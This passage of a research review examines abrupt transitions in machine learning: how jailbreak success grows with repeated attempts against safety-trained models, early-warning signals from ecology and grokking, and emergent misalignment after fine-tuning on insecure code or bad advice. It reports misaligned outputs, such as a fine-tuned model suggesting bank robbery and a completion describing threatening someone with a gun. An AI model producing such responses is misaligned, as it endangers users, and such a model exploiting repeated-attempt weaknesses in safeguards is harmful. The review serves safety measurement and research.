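Biroli tested this on five models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. After rescaling, their results followed one family of curves, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (σ of about 1.8) clearly separate from the three models with smaller spreads. For larger M, he had to use the measured mean and spread instead of those from the closed formula. The rescaled curves support a nearly normal distribution of E, but they are weaker evidence for the physical picture, because any other mechanism that produced the same distribution would give the same curves.

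A normal distribution has fewer extremely resistant prompts than a power law requires, so the failure rate falls more and more steeply on logarithmic axes as N grows. The local exponent, the steepness at a given N, approaches (log z)/σ² for large z and therefore increases without limit. The table shows this exponent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with labels from the HarmBench classifier.

| Variants, one response each | Measured exponent | Trap model |
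|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| 300 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| 1,000 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| 3,000 | 0.65 | 0.63 |

Ten times as many attempts would reduce the failure rate by about a quarter at an exponent of 0.13 and by more than three quarters at 0.65.

The difference affects long forecasts. Biroli fitted both the trap model and Feng and colleagues' Beta distribution on up to 100 variants, then predicted the failure rate for up to 10,000. For the two Qwen models under three sets of labels, the trap model's predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.05 to 1.2, and the Beta distribution's by 1.25 to 1.9. The trap model also had smaller errors when he fitted both on half of the 400 prompts and predicted the other half.

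The evidence for barriers inside the network is less direct. A linear probe of the internal state at the end of the prompt explained 69% of the variation in log p between variants of the same prompt. Biroli also reports that safe and unsafe responses form two basins along one internal direction. But he constructed that direction from the difference between safe and unsafe responses, so some separation is expected.

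He then steered Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct along the direction at five equally spaced strengths, from strongly toward safe to strongly toward unsafe. The rate of unsafe responses rose from 1.9% to 3.3%, 6.1%, 12.7% and 25.1%, roughly doubling at each step, with no sign of a threshold. These are averages over 30 prompts, so the rates for individual prompts could still change more steeply.

### Errors that accumulate with attempts

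A judge that sometimes mislabels harmless responses as jailbreaks will eventually record a success on every prompt. If it wrongly flags 1.4% of harmless responses, it will report a jailbreak on 76% of safe prompts after 100 attempts at each.

Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests, unchanged, to Llama 2-7B. With one response per request, the success rate was 0%. With 100 responses per request, it was 100% according to a judge that checked only for refusal phrases, and 50% according to a language model that scored how specific and convincing the answers were. Some responses were incoherent or off topic.

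Biroli's main judge, Granite Guardian, had a similar problem. When he checked a sample by hand, only 14% of the responses Granite had flagged were harmful, compared with 79% for HarmBench. On the 20 hardest prompts, just 2 of the 97 responses flagged by Granite alone were harmful. The far end of a success curve depends on these prompts, so that part of Granite's curve mostly reflects Granite's errors. The trap model's forecasts also held with HarmBench's labels, so Granite's errors are unlikely to explain their accuracy.

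### Two explanations for an exponential ending

Some measured failure rates follow something like a power law at first and then fall exponentially. Biroli argues that this can come from the size of the test set. With P prompts, the failure rate is the sum of P exponentials divided by P. After enough attempts, the hardest prompt accounts for nearly all remaining failures, and the rate becomes

(1 − p_min)^N / P

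where p_min is that prompt's probability of success. In the two-prompt example, this happens after about 50 attempts. A larger test set would probably include harder prompts, so the exponential would begin later.

Biroli checked this by drawing random subsets of his 400 prompts. Each subset followed the trap model until its hardest prompt dominated, which happened at larger N in larger subsets. The test used Granite's labels, so judge errors probably affected where the change occurred. With HarmBench's labels on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the trap model predicts the change near 20,000 variants, beyond the 10,000 tested.

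Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, give a different explanation. They consider the largest probability of a safe response that any prompt can approach. If it is 1, some prompts are almost perfectly safe and the failure rate follows a power law. If it is e^(−m) with m above 0, even the safest prompts keep some chance of an unsafe response, and after k attempts the failure rate is proportional to

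k^(−v) × e^(−mk)

where v depends on how common nearly safest prompts are. In their experiments, curves without an attack looked like power laws, and strong attacks added the exponential term. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct showed it clearly under attack, but a stronger OpenAI model did not.

The size of the test set could also produce this contrast. A strong attack raises p_min, so the hardest prompt dominates the result after fewer attempts, possibly within the range tested. Using more prompts would help distinguish the explanations, because a change caused by the size of the set should keep moving to larger N, while one caused by a true minimum risk should stop moving. Biroli's subsets favor his explanation for his own data, but they don't show which explanation is right for Halder and colleagues' attacks, which change the prompt in a more targeted way than random variation does. In both explanations,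 each prompt's probability stays fixed across attempts, so neither involves a model that switches after a certain number of attempts.

### Why early successes are common

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested Anthropic's models with up to three rounds of refinement. The first round produced 247 of the 477 successes against Fable 5 and 364 of the 670 against Fable 5.1.

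Selection alone could produce this pattern. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 requests have a 50% chance of success in each round, the other 900 have a 1% chance, and testing stops after a success. The expected numbers of successes in the first three rounds are 59, 34 and 21, so 52% come in the first round. No request becomes harder, but the success rate among the remaining requests falls from 5.9% to 2.3% because most of the easy ones have succeeded and left the pool. Refinement could also become less effective with each round. Comparing later rounds with fresh first-round attempts on the same requests would help show how much each explanation contributes.

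### Forecasting risk without locating a switch

Success curves help predict total risk. Feng and colleagues used 200 attempts per prompt to estimate how many it would take to reach a 95% success rate. In three cases, they predicted 466, 382 and 197 attempts and measured 484, 320 and 223. Each forecast applies to one combination of prompts, attack and judge, and a different set of prompts can change the fitted values.

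Even a perfect success curve could not reveal a switch point in the model's policy, and the number of attempts needed for 95% success is not one. If p is a prompt's chance of success on each attempt, the failure rates after 1, 2, 3 and more attempts are the averages of (1 − p), (1 − p)², (1 − p)³ and so on across prompts. These rates determine how many prompts have each value of p, but not which prompts those are.

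Suppose that ten increasingly blunt wordings of a request have success probabilities of 0.95, 0.85 and so on down to 0.05, so the policy changes gradually from one wording to the next. If the first and last wordings swapped probabilities, the probability would jump by 80 percentage points between the first and second wordings, and again between the ninth and tenth. The success curve would still be the same for every N, because it doesn't depend on the order of the wordings. Forecasts of rare behaviors from the largest probabilities in a sample have the same limitation, since they also discard the order of the inputs.

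## Early-warning signals in ecology and in grokking

Early-warning signals are measured in one system while a control parameter moves toward a transition, so they depend on the order of the inputs, unlike success curves. Most of the evidence on their reliability comes from ecology and climate science. In *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (2009), Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues considered such transitions extremely difficult to predict, but suggested that generic signals may exist for a wide class of systems, from ecosystems to financial markets.

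### When to expect a warning

Critical slowing down should precede a transition if a slowly changing condition weakens the pull back to the current state, disturbances stay small, and measurements are frequent enough and continue long enough to reveal the slower recovery. A whole-lake experiment came close to meeting these conditions. *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) reports that researchers gradually added top predators to a lake over three years to destabilize its food web, and monitored a neighboring lake for comparison. Warning signals appeared more than a year before the food web finished changing, but after the change had begun.

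Other abrupt changes may not give this warning. A large random disturbance can push a system out of a valley that has not become shallower, and a fast change in conditions can carry it past the tipping point before slower recovery shows up in the data. *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) reviews cases where sudden shifts and critical slowing down each occur without the other. Whether a declining population gives warning therefore depends on the cause of the decline. *Early warning signals of extinction in deteriorating environments* (2010) predicts slowing down before an extinction when a worsening environment creates a tipping point in the population's growth.

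*Distinct routes to phase transitions in spatial activation systems* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a network model with a transition that has no reliable warning. Each node switches on permanently once enough of its neighbors are on. Under some conditions, switching on random nodes almost never activates the whole network, but switching on one small cluster does. Such a system could therefore look safe even after many random tests.

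Noise and scarce data can also leave little time for a warning. *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (2023) calculates the limits on early warning for a major system of ocean currents, using a control parameter λ that rises toward a critical value of 0. With a 50-year window of data, a rise in variance is detectable only after λ passes about −1.2. Detecting a rise in autocorrelation at that point would take about 75 years of data. Once λ passes about −0.4, random fluctuations will on average tip the system in less than 50 years.

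The standard indicators sometimes give conflicting results. In a laboratory experiment on heat-driven sound waves, *Early warning signals for critical transitions in a thermoacoustic system* (2016) reports that variance gave a warning, while autocorrelation fell as the transition approached. Autocorrelation rose only when a loudspeaker added noise.

Masuda proposes a stricter test than looking for a rising trend. It raises an alarm when an accelerating curve of the kind expected near a bifurcation fits the variance much better than a straight line does. In 100 simulations of a system with two stable states, the alarm always came before the fold. The method also estimates where the fold lies, but the earliest alarms placed it much too soon, and later ones were more accurate.

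### Ten honey bee colonies

*Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) studies a case where theory does predict slowing down. In its simplest model, hive bees become foragers, and the control parameter is the foragers' death rate. As this rate rises, the healthy colony shrinks to zero. There, the healthy and empty states exchange stability in a *transcritical* bifurcation, without a jump in the colony's size. By Masuda's formula, variance near such a point doubles each time the distance to it halves.

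Even in simulations, the increases in variance and autocorrelation took about 1,600 days of a 10,000-day run to become statistically significant. In one-year runs, no lasting signal appeared, even with ten measurements a day.

Proverbio and colleagues then analyzed temperature records from ten hives in northern Italy in 2018. Five had severe mite infestations and eventually collapsed, while the other five received treatment and survived. Sensors recorded the temperature every 20 minutes. The researchers scored each indicator by its *AUC*, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen colony that collapsed above a randomly chosen one that survived. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

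| Indicator | AUC, daily averages | AUC, 20-minute data |
|---|---|---|
| Rising variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Rising autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Falling mean temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

With only five hives in each group, an indicator with no predictive value would typically score about 0.19 above or below 0.5, so none of these scores is clearly different from chance.

They also set an alarm threshold for mean temperature, the best indicator, using the same ten hives. With the 20-minute data, the alarm went off 17 to 38 days before a marked shift in temperature in four of the collapsing hives, and 11 days after it in the fifth. But it also went off in all five surviving hives, and in three of them this was 19 to 31 days before a similar shift. With daily averages, it went off in three of the five collapsing hives and all five survivors. Nobody knows exactly when the hives collapsed,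 so the lead times before collapse are unknown.

Hive temperature was also a poor stand-in for colony size, because in several hives it stayed stable while the colony shrank. The fluctuations were strongly correlated over time even in healthy colonies, which can hide the extra correlation that slowing down would add.

### False alarms and rare events

Warning signals can appear when no transition is coming. *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) identifies classes of systems that always produce these false signals. *Echoes Before Collapse* (Babazadeh Maghsoodlo, Anand and Bauch, 2025) compares simulated *flickering*, in which noise flips a system back and forth between two states before a tipping point, with systems where only the noise grows. In most of the six simulated systems, variance separated the two cases with an AUC near 0.5,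 about chance level. A neural network trained on simulated examples did much better, but missed the flickering in two of five real records.

When transitions are rare, most of the alarms from even a fairly good detector will be false. For example, if 20 of 1,000 cases tip, a detector that catches 80% of those and gives a false alarm in 10% of the others will raise 16 correct alarms and 98 false ones.

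| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tips | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Does not tip | 98 | 882 | 980 |

Only 16 of the 114 alarms (14%) are correct. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1.6%. In a test set where half of the cases tip, as in the honey bee study, 89% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. A result from a balanced test set can therefore be very misleading about how a detector will perform in use.

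Real detectors may be much worse than this one. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) reports that, in a simulated system, a variance detector tuned to catch 90% of transitions had a false-alarm rate of 49%. With a base rate of 2%, fewer than 4% of its alarms would be correct. Repeated checks make this worse because false alarms accumulate, as a judge's errors do over many jailbreak attempts.

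Choosing cases because they collapsed creates a related error. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012) describes simulations of systems that were not approaching a tipping point. Researchers selected the runs that collapsed by chance and found the same trends in variance and autocorrelation that usually count as warnings. Finding a signal before most known collapses therefore doesn't show how often a collapse follows the signal. The same applies to studies that include only networks that grokked.

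### Grokking in modular arithmetic

*Modular addition* wraps around like the hours on a clock. On a clock with 97 hours, 60 + 50 is 13. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, trained a small transformer on 1,881 of the 9,409 possible pairs of numbers. It got those right after about 500 steps but stayed near chance on the rest for thousands more. On average, it grokked at step 14,360, when its test accuracy reached 99%.

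Truong and colleagues summarize earlier findings on how such a network does the addition. The network represents each number as an angle on each of several circles, and the angle increases at a different rate on each circle as the number grows. Adding the angles adds the numbers, and complete turns make no difference, so the method also works for pairs that were not in the training data.

Truong and colleagues measured how closely the internal states matched these circular patterns, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score rose from about 0.12 at the start to 0.25 after 200 steps, and then gradually to 0.62 at grokking. This fits the gradual growth that Barez and colleagues describe, and measuring it could give early warning of grokking.

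### Five predictors of grokking

Five papers from 2026 propose such measurements. Their lead times are not directly comparable, because the tasks, training speeds and definitions of grokking differ.

| Signal | Task | Runs | Lead time | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss-landscape curvature | Translating commands; nesting depth of parentheses | 13; 16 | 800 to 112,000 steps; 200 to 65,000 steps | Not measured |
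| Class separation | Modular multiplication | 8 | 500 to 1,300 steps | Not measured, since every run grokked |
| Spectral entropy | Modular addition | 10 | 1,020 steps on average | No rate given |
| Gradient-cascade dimension | Modular addition | Six model sizes | 100 to 200 epochs, for groups of runs | No alarm rule |
| Distributional residuals | Modular addition | 5 that grokked, 12 that did not | 1,068 steps (median) | 50% |

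*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) measures curvature by updating one copy of the weights on two batches of data in sequence, and a second copy on the same two batches in the opposite order. If each batch's gradient were the same everywhere in weight space, the two copies would end up identical. The *commutator defect* is the distance between them divided by the product of the two step sizes. The method gives a warning when the defect exceeds both 20 and ten times its starting value.

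Whenever this alarm went off, it did so before grokking, but its timing is a poor predictor of when grokking will happen. In three runs on the parentheses task, the alarm went off at step 200, and the networks grokked at steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500. In two runs on the command task, it went off at step 1,500, and the networks grokked at steps 4,000 and 16,000.

Xu also reports that the lead time grows more than proportionally with the grokking time. An alarm that always came at the same step would produce the same pattern. If it came at step 1,000, the lead would be 1,000 steps when grokking occurred at step 2,000 and 19,000 steps when it occurred at step 20,000.

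False alarms are possible. In Xu's earlier work on modular arithmetic, curvature also grew 30- to 50-fold in networks that did not grok, although they may not have met the alarm's other condition. Some of the reported numbers also disagree. The text gives 14 parentheses runs with a positive lead, but the table lists 15. Xu reports that increasing the defect made grokking 32% faster than the fastest ordinary run on the command task, but the reported step counts of 8,500 and 9,500 imply about 11%. Suppressing the related weight changes delayed or prevented grokking on all three tasks, so the evidence for that effect is more consistent.

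Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, measures whether a network's internal states group test examples by their correct answer. The signal is the average squared distance between the centers of different groups, divided by the average squared distance between examples and their own group's center. The method raises an alarm when this ratio reaches 2.5 times its value at step 3,000.

The rule can't give an alarm before step 3,000, which matters when training is fast. With 40% of the data used for training, the network grokked at step 3,000 and the alarm came 500 steps later. With 50%, the grokking and the alarm both came at step 3,100. Golwala attributes the lack of advance warning to internal reorganization and generalization happening together when data are plentiful, but the choice of baseline had already ruled out a useful warning.

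The alarm also tends to come when generalization is partly under way. In five runs, test accuracy 200 steps after the alarm ranged from 7% to 99%. Golwala also reports that the ratio's variance fell 1,696-fold after grokking, and takes this as evidence of a phase transition. But the ratio's standard deviation fell only from 122% to 62% of its mean. Both figures can be correct only if the mean fell about 21-fold, and the ratio is supposed to rise. If the variance instead rose 1,696-fold, the mean would have risen about 81-fold, so the reported direction is probably wrong.

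Spectral entropy measures how evenly a network's internal states vary across directions. Truong and colleagues calculate the share pₖ of the variance along each of d perpendicular directions and then take

H = −(Σ pₖ log pₖ)/log d

The entropy H is 1 if the variance is spread evenly across directions and 0 if it all lies along one. The paper reports that H fell below a threshold of 0.609 before grokking in all ten runs. However, 0.609 is the average H at the moment of grokking, and the values ranged from 0.584 to 0.654 across runs, so at least one run grokked before H fell to the threshold. The lead of 1,020 steps comes from a different rule, which detects a rapid drop in H.

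They also forecast the remaining time from how far H is above the threshold:

remaining steps = 245,000 × (H − 0.609)^1.65

At H = 0.70, grokking is forecast to be about 4,700 steps away, with a 95% range of roughly 6,000 steps either way, so it could be imminent or more than 10,000 steps away. The claimed average warning of 12,370 steps is much longer, but it is counted from when the forecast first comes within 20% of the correct step, a point nobody could recognize during training. The reported average error of about 3% applies to the last step before grokking, when predicting "now" would be more accurate.

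One correlation in the paper, −0.248, lies outside its stated confidence interval of −0.049 to 0.050. Entropy also falls in another type of network that never groks, so the signal would produce false alarms there.

Wang (2026), in *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers*, applies a model of earthquakes to a network's gradient, which has one number per weight. Wang places these numbers on a random graph. The largest tenth pass part of their value to their neighbors, which can set off a cascade of further transfers. The cascade dimension D describes how the size of the largest cascade grows with the number of weights N, as N^D. D averaged 1.12 before grokking and 0.92 after it.

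Calculating D requires networks of several sizes, so it cannot forecast grokking in a single run. Wang also aligned the runs by when they grokked, which is known only afterward. Without this alignment, D does not clearly cross 1 in the networks that grokked. At 100 to 200 epochs before grokking, D was higher in the networks that never grokked than in those that did, but Wang did not test an alarm on new runs. The second task, XOR, has only four possible inputs and no separate test data, so it does not involve grokking in the usual sense.

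Only Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026) properly address false alarms, in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*. They record the log-probability of the correct answer on 100 training examples and summarize the distribution at each step. Over a short stretch of training, they fit a linear rule that predicts each summary from the previous ones. The *residual* is the part that the rule fails to reproduce. They raise an alarm only when the residual exceeds ten times the baseline in two consecutive stretches.

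The residual separated test runs that grokked from those that did not with an AUC of 0.93. But the alarm went off in six of the twelve runs that did not grok, as well as in four of the five that did. If only 2% of runs grokked, about 3% of such alarms would be correct. On another set of runs, the same rule gave almost no alarms, and none for the networks that grokked. When the researchers scored 22 runs by their largest residual, the AUC was 0.41, compared with 0.98 when they used the overall size of the weights.

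### Forecasts with blind tests

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) tests predictions more rigorously. Its main experiments concern *induction*, the ability to continue a repeated sequence. If "A B" appeared earlier and A appears again, the model should predict B. In transformers, this usually takes two attention heads. A *previous-token head* in the first layer records which token came before each token. An *induction head* in a later layer uses this record to find what followed A last time. The previous-token head is therefore a known precursor of induction.

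Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their random seeds. Howe counted a model as having learned induction when its advantage in predicting repeated text reached 2 nats, a factor of about 7.4 in probability, at two consecutive checks. This happened between steps 5,650 and 7,400. Another 15 models could not learn induction, because ten had training data without repetition and five had only one layer.

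The alarm went off when a score for the previous-token head reached 0.10. In all 30 runs, this happened before the ability appeared, with a median lead of 975 steps, about 15% of the time to emergence. The alarms went off in almost the same order as the models acquired the ability, with a rank correlation of 0.977. None of the 15 blocked models triggered the alarm.

Howe also tested a simple baseline, the best training-loss threshold chosen with hindsight, and it predicted the order equally well, with a correlation of 0.977. But its median lead was only 50 steps, so it mostly detected the change as it happened. A published formula based on the training settings gives the same prediction for all 30 runs, because the settings were identical. Early gradual improvement in copying did not predict the timing, with a correlation of −0.03.

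Howe then used the alarm to forecast an interval for when the ability would emerge. In half of the runs, Howe measured how far emergence typically fell from 975 steps after the alarm, and used these errors to set intervals for the other 15 runs that should contain the emergence time 90% of the time. The intervals had a median width of 300 steps, compared with the 1,750-step spread of all emergence times, and all 15 contained the actual time. This is a good result, although it is compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%.

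For the blind tests, Howe fixed the rule and recorded it in a public code repository before starting new runs. The rule predicted that the ability would appear 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm. It was correct for all 10 models with a wider network and less repetition, and for 9 of 10 models trained on a different artificial language. Each test also included three blocked models, and none of them triggered a false alarm.

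Howe next built a language in which the previous-token head is useful even without induction. The original alarm then went off in all ten blocked models. Requiring both the head's score and an early improvement in copying at the same check eliminated these false alarms. With this rule, the median lead was 1,900 steps, and the alarms predicted the order of ten runs perfectly. The appropriate rule for each setting gave no false alarms among 33 blocked models. But this result is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 11%, which would leave the base-rate problem unsolved for rare events.

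The fixed delay of 975 steps also depended on the training settings. Halving the learning rate made the gap between the alarm and the ability 2.27 times as long. Across 80 runs, a proportional rule worked better, with the ability appearing at about 1.19 times the alarm step. Howe fixed a range of 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step and tested it at a new learning rate, where it was correct for all five models. For an alarm at step 5,000, this range runs from step 5,550 to 6,800, which is about four times as wide as the original intervals.

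The precursor also appeared before the ability in published checkpoints from three families of language models. These checkpoints cannot be used to test forecasts for individual runs, because each configuration has only one run.

The results for grokking were less encouraging. Howe analyzed 466 runs, some with interventions that changed when grokking happened. One forecaster gave a median of 10,400 steps' warning under ordinary training, but it gave no advance warning when an intervention controlled the size of the weights. In another set of runs, the networks that could not grok still learned part of the structure, and no forecaster kept the false-alarm rate at or below 5%.

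In a preregistered confirmation test, a spectral signal that needed no labels produced false alarms on new runs that could not grok. It had mostly detected the interventions. Before that test, it had looked like the best predictor, with a lead of 34,200 steps.

Hennick and Corlouer (2026) propose another spectral signal, *spectral heat capacity*, in *From Density Matrices to Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*. It is analogous to heat capacity in physics, which reflects the size of a system's energy fluctuations and often peaks at a phase transition. They apply it to four kinds of transition in neural networks. According to Howe, they do not report lead times, false-alarm rates, calibrated forecasts or comparisons with simple baselines. The signal may be a useful indicator, but how well it forecasts transitions is unknown.

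### Critical slowing down or an earlier stage of learning

None of the five grokking predictors measures how quickly a network recovers from a disturbance. Class separation, spectral entropy and Howe's previous-token score all track the solution as it forms, so they are better described as measures of earlier stages of the same learning process. In the runs by Truong and colleagues, spectral entropy had a correlation of −0.82 with the match to circular patterns, as one would expect if both reflect one gradual reorganization.

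Truong and colleagues' forecasting formula describes entropy falling faster as grokking approaches. They see the formula as consistent with critical slowing down, but it does not describe recovery from perturbations. Xu's curvature signal, the commutator defect, also differs from critical slowing down. It rises with curvature, whereas slower recovery during training means that the loss becomes flatter in some direction.

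The residual study by Wang and colleagues comes closest to a direct test. They disturbed the weights slightly and found that the networks deviated about three times as much when the residual was high as when it was low. This is evidence of fragility, but it comes from nine runs, and they did not measure how long the networks took to recover. Their linear rule could in principle provide a recovery rate, but when the residual is high, the rule fits poorly and they warn against interpreting its details.

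A better test would disturb the weights at many checkpoints, continue training, and measure how long each network takes to match an undisturbed copy again. It would also need networks that never grok as a comparison. The same distinction matters for gradient peaks before emergent misalignment and for critical slowing down in human conversations.

Critical slowing down would have a practical advantage over Howe's method, because it does not require researchers to know which behavior is about to appear. Howe's method depends on a known precursor, and researchers have not yet identified one for most of the abilities that worry safety researchers.

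### From a training step to a dangerous input

Early-warning methods for training forecast changes by tracking a model's weights over time. In a search for dangerous inputs, the weights are fixed and the huge set of prompts has no natural order. Applying these methods there first requires a path through the prompts, such as a series of small rewordings, along which the model moves from refusal to compliance.

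Testers also need a signal they can calculate for each prompt. Class separation and spectral entropy describe whole sets of examples, and the commutator defect requires updates to the weights. The position of the model's internal state along a refusal direction could replace them. This signal would have to change while the model still refuses, but not on similar paths that never lead to compliance. Those paths would correspond to Howe's blocked models. The signal's threshold would then have to work on new topics and new styles of attack.

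Critical slowing down also requires a state that persists and can recover from a disturbance. Separate prompts to a fixed model do not provide such a state, but a long conversation might.

If a signal met these conditions, false alarms would be less of a problem than they are in ecology, because a tester can check an alarm by sampling responses to the prompt. In the example with a 2% base rate, checking the alarms would find one real case for every seven checks, compared with one in 50 for random checks. Even though about 86% of its alarms would be false, the detector could make the search about seven times as efficient, as long as calculating the signal takes much less compute than sampling the responses.

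A training forecast can also help without any such transfer, by showing developers when to test. If a dangerous ability is likely to appear around step 6,000, they can save more checkpoints near that step and test them more thoroughly, though they would still have to find the prompts that trigger the ability.

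## Abrupt changes in alignment during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can change a model's behavior as well as its abilities. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, and the model began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) reports the same effect after training on wrong advice about health, law, cars and other subjects. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to make money.

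Researchers have studied the change using two control parameters, the training step and the share of harmful examples in the training data. A fold is possible in principle along the training step. Researchers usually train a separate model for each share of harmful examples, so sweeps over that share cannot reveal hysteresis.

The usual order parameter is the share of misaligned responses. In one common setup, a judge model scores each response from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and a response counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The alignment cutoff can make a gradual decline in scores look abrupt. Suppose the alignment scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. As their average falls from 60 to 40 to 20, the share below 30 rises from 0.1% to 16% to 84%. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that results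 depend on the judge and the cutoff, and that general damage from fine-tuning can be hard to distinguish from misalignment.

### A direction that turns during training

Turner, Soligo and colleagues claimed to have found a phase transition in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They kept the model's original weights fixed and trained only a small *adapter*, a set of extra weights. A rank-1 adapter, the smallest kind, changes a layer's output for an input x from Wx to

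Wx + s(a·x)b

where W is the original weight matrix, a and b are vectors learned in training, and s is a fixed scale. The adapter reads one number from the input and adds that much of a single direction, b. This resembles activation steering with a strength that depends on the input.

With so few weights, researchers can follow the direction as it changes. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, describe the measure. For a vector v at step t, it is the cosine of the angle between

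v(t − 5) − v(t) and v(t + 5) − v(t)

The cosine is −1 if the vector moves in a straight line, 0 if it makes a right-angled turn and 1 if it reverses. According to *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026), Turner and colleagues found that models of several families and sizes learn the misaligned direction within a short span of training steps.

The cosine can peak because of noise rather than a meaningful turn. Random movements in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular to each other, so if the vector's steady movement slows until noise dominates, the cosine rises from −1 toward 0 even though the model has learned nothing new. Rao and colleagues left out steps with very small movements for this reason.

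*Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* locates the behavioral evidence in "misalignment scaling behaviour", which appears to mean how misalignment responds when researchers multiply the trained adapter by a factor. This evidence needs similar caution, because such scaling can make misalignment rise steeply during training even when the adapter learns at a steady rate. Suppose the log-odds of a misaligned response are −6 + 0.04st after t training steps, where s is the scaling factor. With s = 1, the probability rises to only 12% over 100 steps. With s = 5, it rises from 10% to 90% between steps 19 and 41.

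A jump that appears only in scaled-up adapters would therefore be evidence about when the adapter learns its direction, but would not show that the model's ordinary behavior changed abruptly.

### A behavioral change after the gradient peak

Arnold and Lörch (2025) studied the model's outputs more broadly in *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs*. They used a statistical distance to measure how much the distribution of responses changes between checkpoints. They also defined order parameters in plain English, such as how well a response fits human values, and had a judge model score responses on them.

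This makes it possible to measure how much of the total change involves alignment. Sorting responses by a label cannot add information, so the distance between two checkpoints' labels is never greater than the distance between their full outputs. Dividing the first distance by the second gives the label's share of the change. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) report that alignment accounted for about 3% of the shift that Arnold and Lörch measured, and that alignment degraded last, after changes in style and persona had peaked.

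A change in alignment can be important even when it is a small share of the total change in a model's responses. Suppose fine-tuning changes a model's style so much that its old and new responses hardly overlap, and misaligned responses go from 0% to 3%. Measured by total variation distance, alignment accounts for 3% of this change, but the model now gives a misaligned response about once in every 33 tries.

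Arnold and Lörch also found that the behavioral change came after the gradient norm peaked. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* calls this peak an early-warning signal. A warning signal would have to be rare in runs that stay aligned, but gradient peaks may not be. In one of Rao and colleagues' experiments, the gradient norm spiked whenever they changed the training data, including from harmful to safe advice. A gradient peak also differs from critical slowing down, because it means that the data are pushing the weights strongly, not that recovery is slowing.

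### An incomplete replication

Rao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. They also tried the order safe, risky, safe. They used either one rank-1 adapter or rank-32 adapters throughout the model. At every 25th checkpoint, they sampled 50 responses to each of eight harmless questions.

The risky advice caused emergent misalignment. After only 40 safe examples, the misalignment rate fell sharply, and a second round of risky advice did not raise it again. This looked like strong hysteresis, with the model's earlier training protecting it.

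However, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the second round of risky advice misaligned the model again, and they report that the rapid recovery largely disappeared. Perhaps each long answer had provided more training because it contained more tokens. Whatever the reason, a test for hysteresis in fine-tuning has to use two closely matched datasets.

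Format is another surface feature that affects misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote bad medical advice as code, and insecure code as advice, while keeping the content the same. Changing the format reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average across the models and datasets they tried.

The evidence against an internal transition is weaker. Rao and colleagues saw a sudden turn in the rank-1 adapter near step 200 of the first phase. It did not recur in the later phases, but the adapter had learned a direction by then, so those phases do not repeat the original experiment. They also report that the turn did not coincide with a rise in misalignment, but the misalignment and gradient charts they cite both come from the rank-32 adapters. A fair test would measure the direction, the gradient and the behavior in the same rank-1 run, and would also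 measure misalignment with the adapter scaled up.

Their results are good evidence that the behavior is fragile and that turns in an adapter do not reliably indicate it. The results do not rule out the transition Turner and colleagues described.

### Late changes and smooth curves

Schreiber and Goldstein tested GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then compared how the copies completed 240 neutral sentence openings. One opening was "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code completed it with "end the friendship", while the copy trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun.

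Only two of the open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became misaligned with both random seeds. In one DeepSeek run, the two copies stayed about equally aligned through step 8 of 40, by which point the insecure copy had learned 93% of the coding task. Its alignment then deteriorated sharply. In the seven runs with misalignment, the last safe checkpoint had learned 93% of the task on average, so stopping early would have avoided the problem while keeping most of what the model learned.

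The decline might be smooth and only look sharp because neighboring checkpoints were at least four steps apart, with more than 500 training examples between them. Schreiber and Goldstein define a safe checkpoint as one where the two copies do not differ significantly. This test can miss a small difference, so a larger sample of responses could move the apparent onset earlier. The onset also varied between seeds. For Qwen3-235B, the last safe checkpoint was at step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other.

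The training data matter even more than the random seed. All 12 models trained on reckless medical advice became misaligned, on average after learning 39% of the task. Stopping training early could not preserve both alignment and 90% of the skill. Emergent misalignment therefore does not always begin late.

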